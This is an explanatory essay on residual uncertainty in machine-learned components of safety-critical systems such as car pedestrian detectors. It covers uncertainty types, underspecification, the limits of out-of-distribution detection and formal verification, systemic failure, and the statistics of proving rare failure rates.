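# AI systems that control human safety: uncertainty that remains, and how failures are recorded and explained

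## Learned systems in control of safety, and the demand to explain their failures

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers now build such components into cars, medical devices, aircraft functions and industrial robots, where a wrong output can injure someone. They usually do this because the system needs perception. Programmers never managed to write rules that reliably pick a person out of a camera image, but a neural network (a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) can do it fairly well after training on enough examples. However, nobody can predict everything the network will do, and after an accident it can be hard to explain what it did.

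In a simple design for a car that brakes for pedestrians, a camera sends images to a network many times a second. For each image, the network returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. Hand-written software then drops the boxes that score below a threshold, follows the others from image to image, estimates whether the person's path will cross the car's, and applies the brakes if so. Only the detection step is learned, but everything after it depends on the list of boxes. If the network returns no box for a person, the software has nothing to react to. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses, but then the car also brakes for shadows, and a driver close behind may run into it.

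In the process described by the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a person draws a box around each object in each training image and labels it with a class. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its outputs roughly match those labels. Nobody writes a definition of a pedestrian, so the data serve as the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input "between" training examples should get an answer "between" their labels. Smoothness is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms.

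### Risk and uncertainty

The vocabulary of safety engineering is older than machine learning. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, gives the standard definitions for people who draft safety standards. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a moving car. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the car example, the probability depends on how often people step in front of the car, how often the system fails to brake for them, and how often someone still avoids or softens the collision. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place. *Tolerable risk* is the level a society accepts in a given context, and *safety* means freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

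A car that is safe under these definitions can still kill someone. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they advise drafters to avoid the word where they can, such as by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They also call for reviewing the tolerable level of risk when new technology makes improvement affordable, so an unchanged product can fall below the standard.

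*Residual uncertainty*, which is easily confused with residual risk, is what people still do not know about a system or its surroundings after design, testing and analysis, including how large the residual risk is. Suppose a manufacturer estimates that its detector misses one pedestrian in a million, but the test routes hardly ever included wheelchair users. The estimate could be badly wrong without any sign of it in the test results.

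Engineers divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variation in the world, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and better data or analysis can reduce it. The National Academies' account of why machine vision makes mistakes fits this division well, though it does not use these terms. A distant figure in fog may produce an image so ambiguous that more foggy images would not settle whether it shows a person or a post, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from gaps in the training data, incorrect labels, or training that improved accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The boundary depends on the equipment, though. A thermal camera might distinguish the person from the post, which would show that the seemingly irreducible uncertainty came from a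 limit of the old sensor.

### Operating conditions and levels of automation

Designers build each driving system for a limited set of conditions, called its *operational design domain*. Nevada's statute *NRS 482A.046* lists types of roadway, speed ranges and environmental conditions as examples. In medicine the equivalent would be a type of patient or scan. When the data in use differ from the training data, engineers call it *distribution shift*. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural people. Patients who were rare in the training data become common, and the error rate rises.

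The scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' standards association SAE International, is the usual way to state who is driving a road vehicle. The description of the human's role at Level 2 comes from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, and the distinctions among the top three levels come from the older wording in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*.

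| Level | SAE's name | The human's part while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drives, with sustained help such as adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Monitors the road all the time while the system steers and controls speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Need not respond, as long as the system stays in its domain |
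| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Need not drive in any conditions that a human driver could manage |

A driving system at Levels 3 to 5 is called an *automated driving system*, or ADS. The United States road-safety regulator, NHTSA, defines an ADS in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis.

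The levels describe individual features, and a single car may have features at different levels. Emergency braking on its own does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment, but an ADS must also be able to brake in an emergency. The same pedestrian detector could therefore be used in a Level 0 family car, a Level 2 motorway assistant and a robotaxi with nobody in the front seat. If it missed a pedestrian, an attentive driver would catch the error in the family car, but nobody could in the robotaxi. SAE International also defines each role by the system's design rather than by how people behave, so a driver who has stopped watching the road is still classed as the driver, and the level records only who should be watching.

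### Surprises without a broken part

A component is *deterministic* if the same input always produces the same output. Most networks in vehicles are close to deterministic because the manufacturer fixes the weights before sale, although outputs can differ slightly when parallel hardware adds numbers in a different order. A component is *predictable* if people can say beforehand what it will do. People can predict roughly how often each face of a fair die will come up in a million throws, but not the result of the next throw. A deterministic network can still behave in ways that the team that trained it did not expect.

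A deterministic network always gives the same output for the same input, but this is little help in predicting tomorrow's drive, because a car will practically never receive the same image twice. The number of possible one-megapixel colour images, at three bytes per pixel, has more than seven million digits. The National Academies mention a classifier for bears and dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as its main evidence for bears. Its outputs may have been perfectly repeatable, but its designers did not know what they depended on. Staying inside the operational design domain does not remove the problem, because streets are what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle and object keep appearing even under the intended conditions. Determinism is still useful to investigators, who can rerun a decision if they have the exact input and the exact version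 of the network.

Surprises of this sort do not fit the everyday picture of an accident, in which something breaks. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the standard terms. A *fault* is a cause, such as a cracked solder joint in the camera or a mistake in the design. It produces an *error*, a wrong value inside the system. If nothing corrects the error, it may lead to a *failure*, in which the system departs from the behaviour its makers specified or its users reasonably expected.

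When the cause is a cracked joint, a mechanic can replace the camera. If the camera works but the network fails to detect a woman in a long raincoat because the training images contained hardly any long raincoats, there is no faulty part to replace. This is still a failure by Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, since everyone expected the car to brake, but an inspector would find every part as the factory made it. Reinstalling the same network would not help, and every other car of that model has the same weakness because it uses the same weights.

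A system can also fail when every part meets its own requirements, because the parts can combine badly. For example, a detector might label a man pushing a bicycle "pedestrian" in one image and "cyclist" in the next, while the tracking software starts afresh whenever a label changes. The tracker then never collects enough history to predict where he is going, although each module passes its tests. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a *system failure*, and their examples include the loss of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes. They think engineers often make such failures more likely by defining the system too narrowly, as only the mechanism and its direct users. For now, though, they concentrate on the learned component, which they judge unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure on its own.

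### The dependability perspective

Conventional safety engineering deals with design faults by requiring engineers to understand a system thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the *dependability perspective*. It depends mainly on fault avoidance, which means keeping faults out of the design. Fault tolerance, which catches errors before they turn into failures, is used mostly for hardware, and recovery after a failure is the last resort. Relying so heavily on fault avoidance requires very strong claims, typically of less than one failure in a billion demands, which testing alone cannot support. The remaining confidence has to come from "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design deals with them, and how engineers know the design was implemented correctly. Engineers set out that reasoning and its evidence in an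 assurance case or safety case.

The hand-written half of the braking system suits this approach. An engineer can point to the line of code that compares two paths, name the requirement behind it, and reason about all speeds and distances at once. The detector has no such line; its developers arrived at its behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples, and its inner workings are opaque to them. Formal proof helps little. The National Academies observe that it is unclear how to specify mathematically that an image contains a car, and that existing proof methods cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing, which is too weak on its own according to the dependability perspective.

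Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should trust learned components as little as possible. In their 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they would treat each one as an untrusted black box and surround it with guards that check its outputs during operation. The competing view, which they call the *trustworthiness perspective*, seeks assurance in the component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. They accept that real systems will mix the two, and pedestrian detection shows why. A guard can check whether the car is braking hard enough for a pedestrian it has detected, but to check whether the car has missed someone, the guard needs its own perception, which usually means another learned component. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby locate the difficulty in the vehicle's model of its surroundings,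 which is built by learned perception and used to calculate the car's actions.

Bloomfield's *Understanding* (2026) suggests that engineers understand traditional software less well than the 2025 paper claims. The paper holds that they can assure such software because they know exactly how it works. Bloomfield cites a joint initiative of four United States agencies and defence offices, which found that investment in producing software had outpaced investment in understanding it for decades, and that operators could not verify the systems they depended on. It seems that only the best projects came close to complete understanding, and at great expense. Learned components are still harder to understand, because someone with enough time and money could work out what the brake controller will do by reading its code, whereas reading a large network's weights does not give anyone comparable knowledge.

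### The demand for an account after a failure

Understanding a system also helps explain its failures, and aviation set the pattern for doing this. A flight data recorder records what an aircraft was doing before a crash, and investigators compare that record with what engineers know about the design. If the pilot pulled back on the controls and the control surface did not move, investigators can examine the parts that connect the two.

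In *The infrastructure of life 2* (January 2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield asked for something similar for autonomous systems. He proposed that it should always be possible to find out why such a system made a particular decision, and called this a radical proposition. Investigators would need logs of what happened before and during an accident, and he thought it should be illegal to operate a system without a recorder. A conference paper later that year, *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), applied the idea to robots.

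The demand reached a wider public through the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 principles that came out of a conference of AI researchers and others. Principle 7, "Failure Transparency", reads in full: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Under principle 6, systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", and under principle 8, a competent human authority should be able to audit explanations of automated judicial decisions. Principle 7 makes no allowance for feasibility and does not specify who is entitled to an explanation or what would count as one. Someone who asks why a car did not brake may want the chain of events: the camera delivered an image, the network returned no bounding box, and the brake software did nothing. A good recorder can supply that. The person asking may also want to know why the network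 returned no box for a pedestrian in plain view, which a log of inputs and outputs does not show by itself.

Bill Hibbard objected within weeks that the principle was too narrow. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, wanted the public to know what advanced systems are for and how they work, whether or not they have hurt anyone. He and the drafters were using one word for different things, and a third use is common as well:

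- *Openness about the design* covers what the system is for, which data trained it and how it performed in tests. In Winfield's list of the people who need transparency, safety certifiers and the wider public belong here.
- *Information during use* tells the person at the controls what the system is doing now, for instance by showing on the dashboard which pedestrians it has detected. It serves users, who may have a second or two to act on it.
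- *An account after a failure* explains a particular event to investigators, lawyers and the people it harmed. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability*, a principle from the intergovernmental economic organisation, suggests what an explanation of an outcome might contain: the main or decisive factors, the data or logic behind it, or the reason why a similar-looking case ended differently.

Achieving one of these does not achieve the others. A carmaker could publish its network's weights and every training image and still leave an investigator without video of the few seconds before a crash, while another could keep its design secret and hand over that video the next day.

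## Identifying the uncertainty that testing and proof leave behind

Some uncertainty about a learned component remains no matter how much engineers test and analyze it. Several arguments support this conclusion, but they are not equally strong. A theorem holds whatever engineers do, provided its assumptions fit the case. An experimental finding could change with better training methods, and a practical limit could ease with faster computers or more money. The strength of a claim that nobody can ever fully verify a pedestrian detector therefore depends on which kind of argument supports it.

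### From complexity to uncertainty

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) traces the problem to complexity. It builds on ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard about hazards that arise when something in the surroundings exposes a weakness in the design, even though no part is broken. The standard's term for such a circumstance is a *triggering condition*. Low sun behind a pedestrian might be one. Engineers can design around the triggering conditions they know about, but they also have to argue that few dangerous ones remain undiscovered.

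Complexity affects the requirements first. A street is too varied for anyone to list everything that may happen in it, and the concept of a pedestrian does not exist at the level of pixels, which are only numbers. People intend the car not to hit anyone, but they write narrower requirements, for instance that the detector must find 99.99 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres and locate each one to within 20 centimetres. The difference between the intention and the written requirements is called the *semantic gap*. Because of this gap, a car can meet every written requirement and still hit someone the requirements overlooked, such as a person lying in the road.

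A network performs worse if it is too simple for its task and ignores differences that matter, or so flexible that it fits accidental details of the training images. In both cases it may get a new scene wrong, or respond differently to two scenes that look the same to a person. The score it gives a box may also differ from the real probability that the box is right, so the braking software cannot rely on a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance.

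Finally, uncertainty enters the argument that the system is safe. Burton and Herd start from a contract: for every input that satisfies the assumptions about operating conditions, the output must satisfy certain guarantees. No realistic network achieves that, so they relax the contract and ask only that violations be rare enough. The quantity of interest is then

failure rate in use = Σ p(x) · w(x)

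where x runs over all the inputs that the assumptions allow, p(x) is the probability of meeting input x on the road, and w(x) is 1 if the output breaks the guarantee and 0 if it does not. Nobody knows p(x) for every street scene. Engineers instead measure the share of failures in a test sample, which amounts to treating every sampled image as equally likely.

Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on dry days and one in 50 on rainy nights. If 5 percent of the test images come from rainy nights, the measured miss rate is about 0.2 percent. If the cars are then used in a city where rainy nights account for 30 percent of encounters, the true rate is about 0.67 percent, more than three times as high, although the network has not changed. Engineers can correct for a difference like this only if they thought to separate the condition that causes it from the rest.

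Burton and Herd grade such doubts using four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples on the right apply these levels to the detector.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | Whether the next person at the kerb will step out |
| 2 | The value of a probability, given the evidence | The margin of error around a measured miss rate |
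| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | Whether the test images include enough wheelchair users |
| 4 | How the whole situation works | Whether anyone has thought of everything that makes a person hard to see |

Ordinary statistics deal with levels 1 and 2. At level 4 only qualitative judgement is left, so engineers can measure a miss rate with a narrow margin of error and still know almost nothing about what the test left out. Burton and Herd want uncertainty to be no more than "mild" at all four levels, meaning that there is enough information for a precise judgement. When they apply the scheme to pedestrian recognition, they find potentially severe uncertainty at level 4, because nobody has a complete account of what constitutes a pedestrian. They suggest restricting the environment, requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, and continuing to collect observations after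 release. These measures have drawbacks; for example, a car that treats everything as an obstacle will probably also brake for plastic bags.

Burton and Herd support the scheme for classifying doubts with reasoning rather than measurements. Two engineers could place the same doubt at different levels. However, the scheme does make clear that collecting more test images of the same kind helps with only some of the uncertainty.

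*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides essentially the same failure rate into three parts, according to what could reduce each one. The first is the difference in failure rate between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture, which better training can shrink. The second is the difference between that best network and the best possible classifier, which a better architecture can shrink. Both come from epistemic uncertainty. The third, called the *Bayes error*, is the failure rate of the best possible classifier and comes from aleatoric uncertainty, as with the figure in fog that might be a person or a post. The division is mathematically exact, but engineers cannot calculate the parts directly because they would need the right answer for every possible image.

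### An open world without a complete specification

A team defining "pedestrian" soon finds cases that are hard to classify. Someone on a kick scooter moves like a cyclist. A child in a toy car looks like a small vehicle, and a worker half out of a manhole has no visible legs. The team can add each case to the instructions for labelling images, but the instructions will only cover cases that somebody has thought of.

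The National Academies describe a more systematic method, in which engineers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a crossing, and specify how much the training data for each scenario should vary in weather, clothing, speed and so on. The method works well for variations that people can name in advance. New objects create a paradox, because once engineers have collected examples of them, they will normally train on those examples, which are then no longer new. Engineers can keep some examples back to test whether the system notices novelty, but the result is informative only if those examples resemble the novelties still to come, which nobody can check before deployment.

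A complete specification can also go out of date. If rental scooters become common after a detector goes on sale, the assumptions about who uses the road no longer hold, and neither do test results that depended on them. Burton and McDermid (2023) write in *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems. They add that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for these conditions.

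This is a practical limit, since no theorem rules out a finite description that covers every pedestrian. Its severity depends on the setting. In a fenced factory cell, the operator controls which objects and people enter, so engineers may get close to a complete list, but nobody has that control on a public road.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Suppose the team trains the detector twice on the same images and changes only the *random seed*, a number that sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Both networks get the same score on test images kept out of training, but one may rely mainly on legs and the other on heads and shoulders. The test cannot distinguish them if legs, heads and shoulders are all visible on nearly every pedestrian in it, but they will behave differently when parked cars hide somebody's legs.

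D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is *underspecified* if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no basis for choosing among them. They wanted to show that copies of a network often have different defects. If two copies shared all their defects, the cause would be something common to both, such as misleading training data.

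Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9 percent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Accuracy fell by 56 points on average, and the seed moved individual copies a few points around that average, so underspecification made the loss harder to predict but did not cause most of it.

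A medical experiment in the same work used ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again differing only in their random starting values. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability differed markedly for a fifth type that was not in the training data. The fifth camera type supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, so some extra variation was likely. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether sample size alone could explain the difference and found this unlikely (p = 0.007).

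Later work has found the effect in other kinds of system. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. The error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on clean recordings from the training source, but by as much as 8.57 points on a separate collection, Common Voice. The run with the lowest error rate on the clean recordings had the highest on Common Voice. Roughly doubling the training material and making it more varied reduced the seed's influence but did not remove it, and training for longer did not help. These results come from a handful of runs on one family of speech models, so the exact figures cannot be assumed to hold for the vision systems in cars.

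There is less evidence from driving. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of a network that plans a car's path, collision rates varied so much between repeated training runs that the researchers compared models mainly by how far the planned path strayed from the recorded one. That measure varies less, but the collision rate is closer to what safety engineers need to know. Variation between training runs also complicates comparisons between products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to estimate how much more evidence a medical-imaging developer needs to claim that its model outperforms a rival's, once the calculation accounts for variation due to the random seed.

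Experiments have found underspecification, and developers can address it by training several detectors and choosing between them with stress tests, for example on people partly hidden by cars. The choice depends on which stress tests the developers think of. For any property they leave untested, the behaviour of the fleet's detector still depends on the random seed used in training.

### Unfamiliar inputs

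Distribution shift can worsen a network's performance even when training has fully determined the network. The National Academies list simulation as one cause, along with gaps in the data and changes in how common each case is. Developers often simulate dangerous events because they cannot safely collect enough real examples, but a simulated image of a child running into the road may lack details that matter in a real one.

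Ordinary testing can overstate a model's driving skill when the test includes places from the training data. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares models trained on the usual division of the data, which allows this overlap, with the same models trained on a division that keeps training and test places apart. Models trained on the usual division scored higher, by about 6 points for DiffusionDrive and about 4 for LTF. The advantage was concentrated at places where the usual training data included a drive. Elsewhere, DiffusionDrive's advantage was close to zero, and LTF did slightly worse with the usual division. Some of the measured skill seems to have been familiarity with particular streets.

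The car could be designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs and slow down. Researchers call recognising such inputs *out-of-distribution detection*, and have proved theorems about when it can work. In the usual mathematical set-up, all training examples come from one familiar distribution. In use, each input comes from the familiar distribution with probability 1 − α and from an unseen one with probability α, and the algorithm must decide which. Detection is *learnable* if there is a single algorithm whose error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of training examples grows, for every pair of distributions under consideration.

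In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar data distributions. One obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. If a person and an unfamiliar kind of statue can produce the same image in fog, no rule applied to that image can separate them. Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. For fully connected networks, a basic type in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, the paper shows that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

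A camera can produce only finitely many digital images, so this theorem does not strictly rule out a detector for them. The detector could store every training image and raise an alarm at all others. However, the alarm would sound almost constantly until the training set contained practically every image that a camera might record on the road, so detection could still be hopeless in practice even if it is learnable in the mathematical sense.

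Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used a weaker definition of learnability that lets the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. They disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues by showing that OOD detection is still not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because any finite set of training images fits infinitely many pairs of distributions that differ in which other images are familiar. But if every unfamiliar input lies more than some fixed distance τ from every familiar one, an algorithm can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate.

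For the pedestrian detector, it is hard to find a distance measure that behaves this way. A distant person may cover 20 by 50 pixels in a one-megapixel image, or 0.1% of it, so a street with an oddly dressed person in it is very close, pixel by pixel, to the same street without her. Developers often measure distance between the network's internal representations instead, but the National Academies warn that networks tend to learn only the features needed for their training task. If unusual clothing made no difference to any training label, the network may represent the woman in the long raincoat in almost the same way as a wall.

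The theorems show that no detector of unfamiliar inputs works everywhere, but not that a particular detector will fail in a particular city. Fang and colleagues also proved favourable results for images that differ clearly in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri think existing methods may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties, so how well these detectors perform in vehicles has to be measured there.

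### What formal verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish a property for a whole set of inputs at once. For a neural network, a typical property is *local robustness*. Engineers take one image in which the network detects a pedestrian and try to prove that no small change to the pixels will make it miss her. If each of the three million colour values may move up or down by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, the proof covers 5 to the power of 3,000,000 images, far more than any test campaign could cover.

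The guarantee is narrower than this number makes it seem. If the camera shakes and the picture moves by one pixel, values along the edge of a dark coat may change by 100, which puts the new image outside the proven set. A proof about one image also doesn't cover images of other pedestrians. Engineers have to choose which images to verify, and Burton and Herd note that this choice rests on assumptions about what is representative, the same assumptions that weaken testing. The computer in the car may also round numbers differently from the one used in development, so engineers must show that the result still holds on the car's computer.

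The calculation itself is hard, and a theorem establishes how hard it is for ReLU networks, a common type. Each unit in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. For any fixed pattern of which units output zero, the network is a linear function, which a computer can check quickly. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verification programs avoid examining most of them by proving that large groups of patterns are impossible or harmless.

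Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general verification problem is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly confirm that a given input breaks the property, but no known method finds such an input, or rules one out, in reasonable time for every network. The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all the puzzles, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and an individual network may be much easier to verify than those built from puzzles.

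Network size therefore limits what engineers can verify today. Bensalem and colleagues surveyed methods for checking robustness, which either handle few neurons or allow only a few inputs to vary. They add that traditional verification is already difficult for conventional programs of several thousand lines, while modern networks have millions of neurons or more.

Faster verification would not be enough, because engineers have no mathematical description of what a pedestrian looks like. They could prove that a detector's answer stays the same near every training image, but the answer might be wrong for some of those images. Bensalem and colleagues therefore aim for guarantees about the probability of failure. These guarantees again depend on p(x), the probability of each input x occurring in use, which engineers cannot get from any proof about the network.

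### Components, people and organisations

Even a perfect detector would be only one part of a larger system. Suppose passengers complain about needless braking, and the planning team responds by requiring a pedestrian to appear in more consecutive images before the car brakes. The detection team, unaware of this change, accepts a slightly lower detection rate in single images because the tracker used to compensate for missed detections. Managers then extend the service into the evening, relying on last year's tests. Each decision might be reasonable alone, but together they could leave the car too little time to stop for someone at dusk.

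Burton and McDermid call the outcome a *systemic failure*, which is much like Bloomfield and Rushby's system failure. They look for its causes in three layers: the technology and the people who use it, the management of its design and operation, and regulation. For example, a driver and an automated system may act on conflicting pictures of the road, or a regulator may permit deployment under rules written for a different technology. Burton and McDermid recommend building systems that can absorb unforeseen events, because protecting only against foreseen events will always leave gaps.

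They define a complex system as one whose behaviour people could not predict even if they knew its parts and how those parts interact. Complex systems are therefore unpredictable by definition. Whether a given robotaxi service is complex in this sense is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how much analysis its operator can do.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his classic *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts both interact in ways operators cannot readily follow and are *tightly coupled*, so that one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may make such systems more dangerous by adding interactions. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so a late detection leaves little time for anyone to step in. A second detector could catch some misses, but the designers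 would need a rule for when the two disagree, and that rule could also be wrong.

Perrow generalises from case studies. He predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, which a regulator needs to know. Inevitable accidents can still be very rare. Airline flying also has complex interactions and little time for correction, yet it became very safe over decades of investigation and redesign.

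### Small functions, ordinary software and human drivers

This does not apply equally to every learned component, and some can be verified. For example, a small network might read three sensors, each with 1,024 possible values, to decide whether to stop a machine. It would have about 1.07 billion possible inputs. A computer checking a million of them per second would finish in about 18 minutes, and the engineers would then know every output. Burton and Herd describe earlier work in which developers could build a convincing safety argument because the learned function was simple.

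Exhaustive checking still depends on someone deciding the right output for each combination of inputs, and on the sensor readings matching what is happening around the machine. It also does not work for images, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Designers who want this certainty therefore have to narrow the task. For instance, a warehouse vehicle can do without pedestrian detection if it stops whenever anything breaks a light beam in front of it. Narrowing the task makes a system less useful, since a car that stopped for every object near its path would hardly move through a city.

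Another objection is that conventional programs are uncertain too, since they contain undiscovered mistakes and run in the same open world with the same imperfect sensors. Bensalem and colleagues see a difference in degree. With clear requirements, engineers can sometimes make a conventional program so reliable that there is a serious chance it is completely correct. They consider this unlikely for learned components applied to real tasks, because failures are too easy to find. Their comparison holds best for programs with a precise job, such as calculating a braking distance. A hand-written pedestrian detector would have no better definition of a pedestrian than a learned one.

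Human drivers have no written specification either. Their limited experience leaves them unprepared for conditions such as a first snowfall, and nobody can prove what they will decide next. If residual uncertainty alone were a reason to keep a system off the road, it would exclude human drivers too. But after more than a century of driving, it is known roughly how often people crash. A new automated system has no comparable record, so its developers have to estimate how often it will fail, and a fair comparison with human drivers depends on how good that estimate is. Drivers' weaknesses also vary from person to person, whereas every car that runs the same network has the same blind spots.

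## Estimating the rate of rare failures

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles of driving. At that rate, an average driver would cover a million miles without a death about 99 times out of 100, so a million miles without a death is weak evidence that an automated car is safe. A record without failures supports a claim about a rare failure only if the record is long compared with the average interval between failures.

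### How long a failure-free run has to be

Let p be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile, whatever happened in the others. The car then gets through one mile with probability 1 − p and through n miles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that the true rate is below p, engineers make n so large that a car with a failure rate of p or more would seldom get that far. For a confidence level C, "seldom" means with a probability of at most 1 − C, so the shortest sufficient run satisfies

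(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p). When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the result becomes

n = −ln(1 − C)/p

If a system completes n trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and the 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. To claim a failure rate below p, they therefore need about 3/p trials without a failure. For example, if a light beam stops a warehouse vehicle in all 600 trials, the engineers can claim a failure probability below 0.5% per trial.

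A 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass the test by luck 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular car has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the car would meet it.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND research institute, applied the formula to road deaths. With p = 1.09 per 100 million miles, a developer needs 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles. More frequent events need far less driving. People report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries,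 at the original confidence level, needs only about 3.9 million injury-free miles.

### After the first failure

A large fleet will sooner or later be involved in a death, and the requirement then grows. The number of failures in n miles follows, to a very good approximation, a Poisson distribution with mean m = pn. If k failures have occurred, the developer needs the m at which

e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!) = 1 − C

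For k = 0, this is the earlier formula. For k = 1 and 95% confidence, m is 4.74, so one death raises the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed for the same claim | Observed deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 0 |
| 1 | 435 million | 0.23 |
| 2 | 578 million | 0.35 |
| 5 | 964 million | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1,556 million | 0.64 |

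The last column shows how much better than human drivers the fleet's test record has to be before anyone can claim that the fleet is better. The developer also has to fix the length of the test in advance. If it plans to stop at 275 million miles if there are no deaths, but to continue to 435 million after one death, a fleet whose true death rate equals that of human drivers gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing by luck rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

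Measuring the rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%. This would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

The software researcher Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's figure of 400 years silly in a mailing-list discussion, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, defended the calculation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he pointed out that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before mass operation begins, whereas Jones's fleet would already be in mass operation. Jones's arithmetic is right, but it describes measuring the risk after society has accepted it.

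### The infeasibility results of 1993

Aviation faced this problem earlier because its targets are stricter. Engineers often require that a critical aircraft function fail catastrophically less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test to show this would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand systems running side by side.

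In a 1993 paper on life-critical software, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody can establish reliability at this level by statistical testing. They also examined two apparent alternatives. One was to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix mistakes, but this also needed far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most of them agreed on.

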